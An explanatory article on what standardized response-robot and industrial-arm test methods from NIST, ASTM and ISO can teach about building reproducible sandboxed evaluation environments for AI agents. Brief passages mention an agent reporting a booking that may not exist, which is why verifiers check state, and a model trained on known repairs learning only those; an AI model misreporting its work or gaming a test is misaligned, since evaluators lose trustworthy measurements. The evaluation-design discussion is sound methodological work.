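# What standardized robot test methods can teach about reproducible evaluation environments for AI agents

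## What is a standard robot test, and what is an evaluation environment for AI agents?

A standard test method is an agreed way to measure what a machine can do. One large set of these methods tests response robots, the remotely driven machines that bomb squads, rescue teams and soldiers send into places too dangerous for people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Homeland Security began work on these tests in 2005. By 2024 the set included more than 50 methods for ground, aerial and maritime robots, and dozens of sites around the world had copied them, according to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*.

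An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its evaluation environment is an isolated computer set up to test it, with files, programs, a task and a way to check afterwards whether the agent did the task. These environments are newer than the robot tests, and practices for building and running them are less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) says that consistent practices for the validity, transparency and reproducibility of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

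NIST says users can directly compare robot results from tests run at different sites and times. People who read AI test scores would like to do the same. Which features of the robot tests made their results comparable, and do those features have counterparts in software?

Three organisations recur in both fields. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops ways of measuring things, from robots to AI models. ASTM International is a private standards organisation whose committees draft, vote on and publish test methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies that publishes international standards, including some on AI testing issued jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). NIST does most of the development of test methods for response robots, and an ASTM committee turns the results into standards.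 Robot developers, emergency responders and test administrators have equal representation on that committee. According to ASTM's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots*, the committee has 24 active standards, one of which only defines terms, and more than two dozen proposals in progress. The division of labour is less settled in AI, though NIST published an outline in 2025 for a general document on AI testing and intended it to fit with the ISO/IEC standards.

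### The four elements

NIST divides a standard test method into an apparatus, a procedure, a metric and a fault condition. The apparatus is a cheap, repeatable representation of a task that users expect the robot to perform, and its difficulty can increase in steps. The procedure is a script for the robot's operator and the test administrator. It is known in advance because NIST wants developers to practise it and improve their designs. The metric is a quantity, such as the number of completed repetitions or the distance covered. The fault condition is a failure of the robot system that prevents it from completing ten or more repetitions in a row, such as a stuck vehicle or a software problem at the operator's controls. NIST's earlier *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* lists only the first three as elements and covers failures under the rules for running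 a test.

None of the four describes the robot. This distinguishes a test method from an equipment specification, which would fix the robot's size, shape, interfaces or other features. Specifications help parts from different makers work together and can lower costs, but NIST worries that they also hinder innovation. A test method leaves the design to the developer. When one sponsor wanted light reconnaissance robots that users could throw, possibly over a wall, NIST put up a wall 2.4 metres high and had each robot carry out a few simple reconnaissance tasks after it landed. The developers chose how their robots would survive the fall. Some changed the wheels or materials, and one programmed the robot to keep its orientation in flight.

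A buyer can still turn a test into a requirement, for instance by asking for a robot that climbs wet steel stairs inclined at 45 degrees. The buyer sets this requirement for performance, so any design that can climb the stairs meets it.

### A robot on a staircase

ASTM's stairs test, *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* (2011, reapproved 2020), is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

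The apparatus is a flight of five steps with a landing at each end. Every riser is 20 cm high, and the flight can be set at 30, 35, 40 or 45 degrees, so the treads range from about 35 cm deep at 30 degrees to 20 cm at 45. The treads are wood or patterned steel, and either can be dry or wet. Whoever commissions the test picks a width of 2.4, 1.2 or 0.6 metres to suit the places where the robot will work.

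Before the test starts, the administrator records the robot's configuration, meaning the exact machine under test with its sensors, radio, arm and other equipment. The operator then goes to a control station where they can't see or hear the staircase and must rely on what the robot transmits. On the administrator's signal, the operator drives the robot from the lower landing to the upper one and back, which is one repetition. The operator announces when the repetition is complete, but the administrator has the authority to judge whether it was.

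The robot fails a repetition if it cannot finish, or if anyone tells the operator how it is doing, touches it or changes its battery. A trial is a series of repetitions, and the robot passes at a given setting with no failures in 10 repetitions, at most one in 20 or at most three in 30. ASTM chose these limits so that a robot with less than an 80% chance of success on each repetition would rarely pass. The test begins on the gentlest dry stairs and moves on to the other surfaces and steeper inclines. The metric is the steepest incline at which the robot passes on all the chosen surfaces. The administrator also records the time, as a secondary measure of efficiency.

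NIST illustrates the scoring with a fictional form for a 45-degree trial. The robot's right track came off on repetition 7, the robot flipped over on repetition 13, and its camera fell off on repetition 28. It completed 27 successful repetitions in 15 minutes, or 1.8 a minute, and barely passed with three faults in 30. On repetition 22, the administrator stopped the clock to replace the safety rope. This did not count against the robot because the rope was part of the test equipment.

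### An agent in a container

A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits, and that carries out the actions the model outputs. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes this process formally as a loop. At step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ from its environment, retrieves relevant stored material *m*ₜ, and draws an action from the model's probability distribution π(· | *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ). The system checks and executes the action, the environment changes, and the loop repeats. Because the action is drawn at random, the same agent can take a different first step from the same starting point, and everything it observes afterwards may differ too.

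Evaluators usually run this loop in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent from affecting the rest of the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a ten-member group of government evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for sandboxing: it reduces security risks and makes evaluations more portable. Portability is the reason that matters for comparing laboratories. A common kind of sandbox is a container, which packages a program with the libraries and files it needs so that another laboratory can run the same package on its own machines.

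Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an invented example in which an agent must fix a security hole that lets people log in with an empty password. An evaluator could place the faulty program in a container and have the scaffold pass the model a description of the problem and a list of tools. The model calls a tool to read the login code, and the scaffold returns the file. The model proposes an edit, runs some tests, reads the errors and edits again, until it signals that it is finished or reaches a limit on time or steps. A verifier, which can be a program, another model or a person, then determines whether the agent completed its task. Here it is mainly a program that checks whether the repaired software rejects both empty and missing passwords. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of repair tasks from real Python projects, similarly requires the repair to fix the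 failing tests, and also requires that it not break any tests that already passed.

The verifier checks the state of the software, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the result depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The stairs test has the same safeguard, because the administrator can overrule an operator's claim to have finished.

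| Part of the test | Stairs | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| Apparatus | Steps and landings | Container with the faulty program and the task |
| Configuration | Robot with its sensors, radio and controls | Model with its scaffold, tools and settings |
| Procedure | Drive up and back from out of sight | Start from a fresh copy and work within set limits |
| Repetition | One return climb | One attempt at the repair |
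| Judge | Administrator | Verifier |
| Metric | Steepest incline passed | Share of attempts or tasks that succeed |
| Fault | A track comes off | The repaired program fails a test |

The analogy between robot tests and agent evaluations is inexact in several ways. A robot's result reflects both the machine and the skilled person driving it, whereas in an agent test the model chooses the actions. The metrics also differ. In the stair test, the stairs get steeper until the robot fails, so the result is an angle in degrees, which means the same thing to everyone. A score of 60% on a collection of repair tasks has no such scale, and two agents can both reach 60% by solving different tasks.

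Of the parts of a robot test, the fault condition is the least developed in agent evaluation. Anthropic defines tasks, graders (its word for verifiers), transcripts and outcomes, but has no term for a fault. An attempt can fail because the agent made a bad repair or because the test was defective. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, found defective tests in which a task might ask for a script without saying where to put it, while the verifier looked in one particular place. Such a defect is comparable to the safety rope on a robot test form, for which the administrator would stop the clock. In a table of percentages, the resulting failure looks like the agent's fault unless someone reads the record of the attempt.

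Agent tests can also unintentionally start to specify equipment. In the password example, Anthropic includes an optional check that the agent called a tool for reading files, a tool for editing them and a tool for running tests. An agent that fixed the flaw with other tools would fail that check, so each check of this kind narrows the range of agent designs the test can compare. The example is meant to show the full range of possible checks, though, and Anthropic adds that in practice coding evaluations mostly rely on tests of the finished code and a model's assessment of its quality.

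The same word can also mean different things to different testers. Anthropic calls a single attempt a trial, while robot testers call it a repetition and use "trial" for the whole series. To robot testers, ten attempts at the password repair are ten repetitions and one trial. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, but notes that others often call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" only for the testing activity as a whole.

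### Repeatability and reproducibility

A test is repeatable if one laboratory gets similar results when it runs the test again under the same conditions. It is reproducible if different laboratories, each with its own copy of the apparatus, get similar results. A test can be repeatable without being reproducible, and NIST wants its robot tests to be both.

Suppose that two laboratories build the 40-degree staircase and each runs three trials of 30 repetitions with the same robot and operator. The first laboratory counts 27, 28 and 27 successes, and the second counts 21, 20 and 21. Each laboratory's counts differ by at most one, so repeatability looks excellent at both. But the overall success rate is 91% at the first laboratory and 69% at the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap of 22 percentage points, which has a standard error of about 6. Under the limit of three failures in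 30, the robot passes every trial at the first laboratory and fails every trial at the second.

Perhaps the second laboratory varnished its treads. More trials there would only make the 69% figure more precise. Someone would have to compare the two sites to find the varnish.

The same thing can happen to an agent. One laboratory might allow an hour for each repair and another 20 minutes, or one container might hold a newer version of a library that the faulty program uses. Each laboratory would get a steady score, but the two scores would differ. The laboratories can't fix this by requiring identical output from every run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model's answers vary even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness from its word choice, for reasons such as how a provider groups requests for processing. For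 agents, as for robots, the success rate over many repetitions should agree between laboratories, even if individual runs differ.

Official guidance does not yet settle these choices. The Network left agent evaluations outside the scope of its 2026 paper because they raise further problems, including scaffold design and sandbox configuration. NIST took a different approach from a fixed test in the draft framework it released in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage method by which organisations build assessments around their own objectives. Robot buyers also tailor their testing, typically choosing 20 to 30 methods to suit a mission. But they choose from a shared set, so two buyers with different missions can still compare results on the stairs test if both choose it.

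## How were the response-robot tests designed so that other sites could copy them?

Two buyers can compare results from the stairs test only if their staircases match. NIST's original plan would have avoided this problem. In *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards*, Messina, Jacoff and colleagues (2005) proposed certified test sites that would each specialise at first in one aspect of a robot, such as mobility, "to avoid issues of conformity between test sites". If only one site measures stair climbing, there is no need to check whether a second site would get the same result.

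NIST later took on the harder job of making tests that others could copy. By about 2013, sites in Texas, Massachusetts, Japan and Germany had each set up part of the suite. A builder in Kobe had to be able to make the same test as one in San Antonio, using materials sold locally, at a price a university or bomb squad could afford.

### What the responders asked for

The Department of Homeland Security started the effort in fiscal year 2004 and began a multi-year partnership with NIST in 2005. Earlier government studies had named robots as a priority for search and rescue, but there were no standards or agreed measures of performance for them. Between November 2004 and February 2005, NIST held three workshops with future users of the robots. These users included members of the National Guard and of twenty urban search and rescue task forces, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)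 sends to disasters such as collapsed buildings.

NIST left robot makers and researchers out of these workshops. Schlenoff, Messina and colleagues explain in *Test Methods and Knowledge Representation for Urban Search and Rescue Robots* that knowledge of existing technology might have biased what the responders asked for. The makers joined later workshops, after the responders had drawn up a substantial list of requirements.

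Getting useful requirements took several attempts. The responders first sorted robots by how they would get in: through a 2-inch (5 cm) borehole, a 24-inch (61 cm) triangular hole or a doorway, or from the air. They then wrote three disaster scenarios. By the third workshop they needed more detail to help everyone picture the same situation, so the organisers brought in thirteen robot categories from earlier programmes at the military research agency DARPA and elsewhere. One category, the "peek" robot, is a small machine that responders throw into a confined space for video. Another is a drone they use to check which roads over the next hill are passable.

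The responders defined a metric for each requirement, and for most they also set a desired value and the limit of what they would accept. The list of requirements grew to more than 100. The responders then voted on which requirements applied to which categories, and NIST gave priority to the most widely applicable ones. The *Wave 1 Requirements Discussion* lists 26 candidates for the first wave of tests. Five had ranked lower in the vote, but NIST added them because tests for the other candidates could cover them too.

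One of the 26 requirements was that a robot's lamp be adjustable, and its metric was yes or no. Responders wanted this because a bright lamp can wash out the picture in a confined space. By 2007 NIST had made the requirement part of a vision test, in which the operator reads one eye chart far from the robot and another close to it, with the lights on and then in the dark. Schlenoff and colleagues point out that a robot with a fixed, strong lamp may show the far chart clearly but wash out the near one. The test measures what the operator can see instead of checking whether the lamp adjusts, so a developer who finds another way to light both charts can still do well.

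SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, started with existing Python projects, so its coverage depends partly on what those projects happened to need. A group of agent users could instead list the jobs they want done before anyone looks for convenient tasks.

### Trying the tests on many robots

NIST turned the high-priority requirements into prototype apparatus and took them to places where responders train. The first exercise was in August 2005 at a desert training site in Nevada. At a later exercise in Maryland, responders operated more than twenty robots, as Jacoff and Messina (2007) report in *Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards*. An exercise in Texas drew about 35 robots, according to Occupational Health & Safety (2008). In the early exercises, NIST hid simulated victims that gave off heat, sound or movement. It wanted the responders to be driving the robots themselves by the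 end.

NIST used these exercises to validate the prototype test methods. It checked whether each test challenged current robots as intended and could be used to identify the best ones. Both responders and developers had to find the test representative and fair. The exercises also produced data on repeatability and reproducibility. By about 2013, NIST had held eight exercises with more than 120 robots, and participants had validated more than 40 finished, draft or prototype methods.

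"It is challenging to develop the test standards as the robots are still evolving," NIST's Elena Messina said after the Texas exercise. Agent evaluators have the same difficulty, since a test that suits this year's systems may be too easy for next year's.

Exercises are infrequent, so NIST also relied on competitions, which bring many different robots to the same apparatus within a few days. The main one is RoboCupRescue, held annually since 2000. It usually draws more than 30 teams and about 300 people, and a single competition can supply over 100 missions. NIST calls competitions "a main driver" of its process, partly because they let NIST refine the apparatus and the procedures at the same time.

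Jacoff (2022), in *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots*, reports that the organisers of the 2017 contest in Nagoya completed almost 500 trials in four days by training team members to run each other's trials. This was a demanding check of the written procedure. If a student can administer a rival team's trial after brief training, a stranger at another site probably can too. The teams also went home knowing how to run the tests in their own laboratories.

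Competitions also spread the apparatus. For the RoboCupRescue contest in Nagoya, the local hosts bought and built all the apparatus, and planned to move it afterwards to a new robot test field in Fukushima. NIST's *Project Report on RoboCupRescue, Nagoya, Japan* (2017) counts 15 test facilities worldwide, including ones then being set up in Japan, Korea and Thailand as a result of the contest. By 2021, hundreds of universities and responder organisations had copied some of the tests, and the league's organisers said there were far too many to track. The tests were designed to spread, so this is a success, but it also means that NIST can't have checked most of the copies.

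When the pandemic ruled out an ordinary championship in 2021, the league planned one without travel. Teams would build the smallest and cheapest tests at home, film their trials from prescribed angles and check one another's scores. The organisers would watch the best teams live by video. This could work only if the apparatus was easy to build from instructions.

After validation, a test goes to a ballot of ASTM's committee of developers, responders and test administrators. This takes time. The 2005 plan scheduled the first wave of tests to be ready for use between fiscal years 2006 and 2008, but the stairs standard dates from 2011. In 2022 the suite had 39 tests for ground robots: 20 published standards, 11 in balloting and 8 prototypes. Some of the backlog exists because NIST keeps adding tests. But sponsors don't have to wait for the ballot, and one of the best-documented tests had its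 effect while it was still a prototype.

### Throwing a robot over a wall

The Throw Distance test has a 2.4-metre wall. The sponsor wanted robots under 10 kg and was especially concerned about their durability, because users might throw them onto a roof or past an obstacle.

The thrower stands on a sheet of board in front of the wall and may throw the robot in any way, with a run-up of two steps. Several circles lie on the ground on the far side, each 4 metres across with a barrel in the middle. The metric is how far down range the robot lands, and coloured discs mark the landing spots. The operator sits at a control station beside the wall, placed to limit their view of the landing area.

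After each throw, the operator drives the robot along the line of the nearest circle to check that the controls respond without too much delay, then reads hazard labels on the barrel to check that the camera still points and focuses. If the robot carries audio equipment, the operator also listens for random numbers playing inside the barrel. The next throw begins only after these checks. A robot that flew a long way but landed with a dead camera would therefore not progress far in the test, and the developer would know which part had broken.

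NIST began validating the method as soon as it had the prototype. Developers were reluctant at first, and some "haltingly" tossed their robots over the wall. Then their engineers began working out how to soften the impact so that a robot could survive ten or more throws in a row. Their work led to new wheels and materials, and to changes in the sprockets that drive the tracks. NIST calls one developer's in-flight control "a real innovation".

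NIST considers the final robots clearly more capable and reliable than the first set, and thinks that without the process they would almost certainly have failed at some point in users' hands. NIST is judging its own test here, and it gives no failure rates from before and after the changes or from the field. The design changes are firmer evidence, because the developers made them in response to the wall.

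The developers were designing for the test, and NIST wanted them to. A robot with softer wheels will probably also survive other walls of about the same height. Designing for the test is riskier with an agent, because a model trained on a known set of repairs may learn only those repairs.

### What the apparatus is made of

The Throw Distance test needs a wall, some board, a few barrels, printed labels and lines on the ground, and most of the suite is similarly simple. NIST chooses cheap, widely available materials so that developers can build the tests to improve their designs and responders can build them to train. Much of the apparatus is made of oriented strand board, a common building panel of wood strands and glue. NIST chose it partly to give every site the same friction surface, with a grip similar to dusty concrete. If one site used painted steel and another used rough timber, the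 same robot might climb well at one and slip at the other.

NIST also tolerates small differences in size to keep costs down. Its documents use metric units, but they give approximate American equivalents where exact ones would rule out materials sold in the US or make the apparatus too expensive. For example, the widest apparatus is given as 2.4 metres or 8 feet wide, although 8 feet is 2.44 metres. The 4 cm difference hardly affects a robot on a staircase, and 4-by-8-foot panels are a standard size in American shops. NIST says such approximations preserve repeatability and reproducibility.

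The suite defines the apparatus widths by the minimum clearance on the robot's path. It originally had three widths, and NIST later added a fourth for very small robots.

| Minimum clearance | Places it represents |
|---|---|
| 2.4 m | Parking lots, roadsides and other outdoor areas |
| 1.2 m | Lobbies of public buildings and parking structures |
| 0.6 m | Aeroplanes, buses, trains and homes |
| 0.3 m | Collapsed structures that a robot enters through a small hole |

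The tester chooses the apparatus width to match the place where the robot will work, regardless of the robot's size. NIST gives the example of a robot boarding an aeroplane on a runway. The robot must climb narrow stairs, turn in the small space by the door, drive down the aisle and reach into the overhead bins, so the 0.6-metre apparatus gives the most relevant result even if the robot barely fits. Builders can also hang removable walls around an obstacle's landings, which force the robot to turn on the spot as it would in an indoor stairwell. Without the walls, the obstacle is more like one outdoors.

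The small sizes save money and space too. Jacoff shows four nested lanes that hold 20 tests and fit into one shipping container.

#### Ramps, posts and crates

The obstacles include stairs, hurdles, gaps and inclined planes. The terrains are surfaces on which a robot keeps driving, often around a figure eight. The simplest hard-surfaced terrains are sets of ramps. In 2007 the ramps sloped at 5, 10 or 15 degrees, either along the robot's path, which pitches it forwards and backwards, or across it, which rolls it to the side. Builders can combine both kinds.

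A stepfield is a rougher terrain made of square posts that stand on end at different heights to imitate rubble. In the 2007 version, the posts were 5 cm wide for small robots and 10 cm for medium ones, while large robots drove over clusters of four 10-cm posts. Builders could arrange the posts as a roughly flat field, a hill or a diagonal ridge. They could also make a confined space by setting one stepfield upside down above another.

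Stepfields, a recognisable part of the suite and an ASTM standard for years, do not meet NIST's aim that tests be cheap and easy to build. Jacoff calls them "the most expensive test we build" and says they were just the first idea, from 2003. NIST also tried elevated crossing ramps, but they were too hard to build and did not provide the intended challenge.

Jacoff's cheaper candidates are terrains made of shipping pallets or crates, which are sold almost everywhere. Thirty pallets are enough for all the pallet layouts, and crates can form hills or have gaps that force a walking robot to place its feet carefully. Neither fully replaces the stepfield, because pallet terrains are not especially hard for remote-controlled robots and crates don't suit tracked robots of any size. Testers who copy the cheapest terrain may therefore be unable to compare all the robots they could compare on a more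 expensive one.

The route across a terrain also matters. In the figure-eight test the robot always drives forwards. A zigzag version, which appeared in 2019, requires it to drive in reverse too. If two sites had identical ramps but one used the figure eight and the other the zigzag, their speeds couldn't be compared fairly, so sites have to report the route along with the surface.

#### Eye charts and light

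NIST tested robot cameras with eye charts like an optician's. An early version used rows of the letter E turned in different directions, and the operator said which side of each letter was open. Later versions use the Landolt C, a ring with a gap. The administrator checks each answer, and the score is based on the smallest row the operator reads correctly, which testers can compare with average human sight. Other sites can copy such a chart for almost nothing, and its score means the same thing in every country.

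Labels for hazardous materials serve as more realistic targets. Each is 10 cm on a side and has a colour, an icon, some text and a number. The operator has to identify any three of these four features.

Light levels need definition too, because a camera that works well in an office may be useless in a cellar. The text of NIST's guide defines "lights on" as more than 300 lux, about the level of an office, and "lights off" as less than 0.1 lux, where a robot can hardly navigate without a lamp. But the guide's sample form for the stairs test sets the lit condition at more than 100 lux. A site with 150 lux would meet the form's requirement but not the text's definition, so two careful laboratories could use different lighting because they followed different pages. This may make little difference on a staircase, but it could change which row of an eye chart an operator can read.

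#### One change at a time

The developers of a NIST test method first decide how to control the environment, then add conditions such as darkness or water one at a time while keeping the rest the same. If a robot climbs dry, lit stairs but fails on wet ones under the same light, water is the likely reason. If the wet stairs were also dark, nobody could tell whether the tracks had slipped or the operator had missed the edge of a step.

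Changing one condition at a time also saves time. Suppose a tester wants to cover four inclines, two tread materials, wet and dry surfaces, and light and dark. Testing every combination would take 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 trials, each of up to 30 repetitions. If the tester starts from dry wooden stairs at 30 degrees in good light and changes one condition at a time, seven trials are enough. But the tester then doesn't learn how the conditions interact. A robot might manage wet stairs in good light and dry stairs in the dark but still fail on wet stairs in the dark, perhaps because the operator can't see that it has begun to slide.

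NIST looks for some of these interactions later. After robots have done the individual tests repeatedly at RoboCupRescue, they face combinations, such as turning a valve while standing on crossing ramps and then on a stepfield. Doing the individual tests first lets evaluators compare a failure in the combined test with the robot's earlier results on each part.

The same approach would work in a sandbox. An evaluator could shorten the time limit in one series of runs, remove the internet connection in another, and then combine the two changes.

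### Why the terrain looks nothing like a disaster

NIST made many of its terrains, targets and tasks abstract on purpose, to keep results repeatable and reproducible. A stepfield, for example, doesn't look much like a collapsed building. NIST had access to a large pile of real rubble at Disaster City, the Texas training centre that hosted exercises, but no one could build the same pile in Koblenz. A drawing can specify the width of a post or the angle of a ramp, and a builder elsewhere can check both with a ruler and a level.

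NIST advises that a robot complete all the standard abstract terrains before it tries the realistic rubble. Drivers learn skills on the stepfield that they will need in the rubble, such as how to right a robot that has rolled over. Whether scores on abstract terrain predict success in the field is a separate empirical question.

Users can also make a test more realistic by replacing the eye chart with a simulated pipe bomb or a trip wire and keeping everything else the same. This makes the result more relevant to a bomb squad, though presumably less comparable with results from sites that kept the chart.

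NIST also does the reverse, putting pieces of standard apparatus into realistic scenes. In an old underground missile silo near its headquarters, it set out barrels with targets facing four directions, so the operator had to manoeuvre the robot around each barrel to see them all. The silo is one of a kind, and NIST acknowledges that such scenarios have limited repeatability and reproducibility, but the targets give observers something to count. When NIST runs a scenario loosely, as a demonstration, it does not add the result to its database of robot capabilities.

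### A scale that suits weak and strong robots

An abstract apparatus is also easier to adjust. The stairs can be steeper, the hurdle can be one, two or three units high, and the gap can be wider. NIST compares a good test to a measuring stick that has to be long enough to measure both the weakest and the strongest robots, with marks fine enough to distinguish the robots in between.

Suppose three robots can climb stairs of up to 30, 35 and 45 degrees. All three pass on a fixed 30-degree staircase, and only the third passes on a 45-degree one, so neither staircase shows that the second robot is better than the first. An adjustable staircase gives each robot a different score, and the weakest robot's developer gets a result to improve on. A new operator can also start on an easy setting of the same apparatus that an expert uses.

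When a test's scale is too short, most robots score near the top and the test separates them poorly. This happened in a 2011 maze test, where operators had to drive robots through a maze and find 20 targets. Jacoff's charts give results for 16 robots, and 14 of them found at least 83% of the targets. The operators also had to identify the targets they found. Those scores ranged from 26% to 100% without crowding near the top, so they separated the robots much better, even though the maze was the same.

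Scores on a fixed set of agent tasks crowd together in the same way once most agents can solve most of the tasks. Evaluators can add harder tasks, but these don't form a scale like the angle of the stairs. They could vary the size of a program or the number of steps in a repair, but a large program can have an easier fault than a small one.

### A test for humanoids

NIST is now applying the method to humanoid robots. In 2013 and 2014 it designed the tests for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and it describes that disaster-response competition as the last rigorous comparison of humanoids. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Aaron Prather of ASTM, who said that investors had since put billions into humanoids without any agreed way to measure what they can do, and that "marketing videos have filled the gap."

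In April 2026 NIST proposed a small set of movement and handling tasks, most of them from its existing standard tests. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* describes them as the minimum to expect of a humanoid sold for industry, homes or health care. Some combine walking with handling objects, and others require the robot to control its whole body while working in a confined space. A minimum helps buyers rule out weak products, but it would do less to separate strong ones unless NIST also makes the tasks adjustable.

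China has taken a different approach with its first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they include minimum results, such as a success rate of at least 90% when a robot picks up a rigid object with one arm. One of the six defines a common simulated test platform, so that different companies can use the same scenes and rules at different times. E Lei, who works on the standards at a Beijing robotics centre, says the figures set "the floor, not the ceiling". But the standards also require a robot to update the data on its own body state at least 200 times a second, which is the kind of rule about a robot's internal workings that NIST's test methods avoid.

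NIST's proposal also changes how other sites get the apparatus. For the response robots, local hosts and laboratories often built their own copies. For humanoids, NIST would build a limited number itself and give them free to American manufacturers and established regional test facilities. This should remove some of the differences between copies at those sites. Everyone else could work from the designs and 3D models, which NIST intends to publish. NIST also intends the models to be used in simulators, where developers could train their robots on a virtual copy of the test.

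Manufacturers could run the tests themselves or take their robots to NIST or another participating site. NIST would collect the results under agreements that protect the makers' intellectual property and, where necessary, their identity, and publish aggregated results to show the state of the art. That may persuade more companies to take part, but a buyer might not learn which robot achieved which score. Saidi's *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program* lists the benchmark among NIST's current and future activities. When NIST published the proposal, it was still asking manufacturers whether these were the right tasks and looking for sites willing to host them.

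## How do tests for manufacturing robots measure accuracy and record conditions?

Most response-robot tests count successes, but factories often need a finer measure. A robot arm that places a bolt 0.3 mm from the right spot may be accurate enough for one customer's bolt hole but not for another's.

Suppose two arms each place 30 parts within 5 mm of a mark. A test with a 5 mm tolerance scores both at 30 out of 30, even if one arm usually misses by 4 mm and the other by 0.1 mm. Recording each distance shows which arm is more accurate. A buyer who needs parts placed within 1 mm can then use those records to compare the arms without another test.

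### Measuring where an arm stops

The usual method for testing robot arms comes from ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), better known as ISO 9283. A tester repeatedly sends the arm to the same commanded pose, meaning the position and orientation it should reach. The attained poses are those it actually reaches, and their positions form a small cluster. ISO calls the mean of these positions the barycentre.

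Position accuracy (AP) is the distance from the commanded point to the barycentre. If the commanded point is (x₀, y₀, z₀) and the barycentre is (x̄, ȳ, z̄), then

AP = √[(x̄ − x₀)² + (ȳ − y₀)² + (z̄ − z₀)²]

Position repeatability (RP) describes how tightly the attained points cluster. For each of the n attempts, the tester works out the distance l from the attained point to the barycentre. Repeatability is the mean of these distances, l̄, plus three times their standard deviation, S:

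RP = l̄ + 3S, where S = √[Σ(l − l̄)² / (n − 1)]

A smaller number is better in both cases. *Analysis of the Accuracy and Robustness of the Leap Motion Controller*, a study of a hand-tracking sensor, applies both formulas. Papers differ slightly on the standard's number of cycles. Suszyński, Wiśniewski and colleagues made 30 approaches to each position and cite the standard for that number in *Study of Positioning Accuracy Parameters in Selected Configurations* (2024). Weng, Capito and colleagues say that it recommends 20 to 50 samples in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025).

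The five attempts below are invented to show the arithmetic. Offsets are from the commanded point, and the arm always stops at the right height.

| Attempt | Offset to the right (mm) | Offset forwards (mm) | Distance from barycentre (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The barycentre is 3.0 mm to the right and 4.0 mm forwards, so the accuracy is √(3² + 4²) = 5.0 mm. The distances in the last column have a mean of 0.12 mm and a standard deviation of 0.084 mm, so the repeatability is 0.12 + 3 × 0.084 = 0.37 mm.

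This arm is repeatable but inaccurate. An engineer could largely correct it, at least near this point, by shifting the command 3 mm to the left and 4 mm back. A scattered arm is harder to correct. If an arm's four attempts land 5 mm to the left, right, front and back of the target, their barycentre is exactly on the target, so the arm's accuracy is a perfect 0 mm even though every attempt missed by 5 mm. The scatter shows up in its repeatability, which is 5 mm.

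An agent that makes the same wrong repair on every attempt resembles the first arm, and its developer has one mistake to find. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show this, because the agent gets 0 out of 30 whether it repeats one mistake or makes a different one each time.

#### What the two numbers depend on

The ISO standard specifies the test conditions. The room should be at 20 °C, and the tester must keep it within 2 °C of whatever temperature is chosen. The arm carries its full rated load and moves at full speed, after a warm-up if the manufacturer specifies one. The five test points lie on a plane through an imaginary cube in the part of the workspace that users will probably need most. One point is at the centre of the plane, and the other four are on its diagonals, about a tenth of a diagonal's length from the corners. Measurement uncertainty can be at most a quarter of the quantity being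 tested, so a tester who reports a repeatability of 0.37 mm must measure to within about 0.09 mm.

A comparison of two robots must use the same cube size, load, speed, paths, number of cycles and environment for both. But ISO allows a room temperature other than 20 °C if the report states and explains it. Suszyński's team reported a room temperature of 24 °C, a 15-minute warm-up and a peak of 56.2 °C on one part of the robot, so a laboratory with a different result could check whether heat might be the reason.

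Unclear details in a report can make a test hard to repeat. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports an average repeatability of 2.63 mm for a cheap arm called ARMADA, compared with around 0.1 mm for more heavily geared arms that work alongside people. The paper describes the four outer test points as near the corners of a plane in a 250 mm cube, but also as a tenth of the cube's diagonal from the centre. ISO measures that tenth from the ends of the diagonal, which would put the points about 173 mm from the centre instead of the 43 mm given by the paper's wording. An arm's errors can vary across its workspace, so someone repeating the test would need to know which distance the team used.

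A single figure for repeatability also doesn't show the direction of the scatter. In one of Suszyński's series, the readings spanned 0.017 mm along one horizontal axis, 0.026 mm along the other and 0.088 mm vertically. An engineer sliding a part into a horizontal slot would care most about the vertical scatter.

A single odd reading can also change the repeatability figure considerably. Suszyński's team found a vertical deviation of more than 0.3 mm in another series and suspected a measurement error. If 29 readings were 0.05 mm from the barycentre and one was 0.3 mm away, the repeatability would be about 0.2 mm, compared with 0.05 mm without the odd reading. Testers therefore need a rule for handling suspect readings before they begin.

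Some failures can't be measured as a distance. With six modules fitted and a 16 kg load, Suszyński's arm couldn't reach and hold the target position. A tester has to report such failures separately, because leaving them out would make the arm look better than it is.

A user still has to judge whether a robot's test results are good enough for a particular job. *Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* reports a repeatability of 7.5 mm for a robot that taps a ventilator's touchscreen. That would be too imprecise for fitting bolts, but the smallest button the robot needs to press is 21 mm square. If the taps centre on the button, its nearest edge is 10.5 mm away.

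#### The same procedure on a humanoid

ISO's "repeatability" describes how consistently the arm moves, which is different from the repeatability of a test. An arm's movements could vary widely within a test and still show the same spread every time the test is run.

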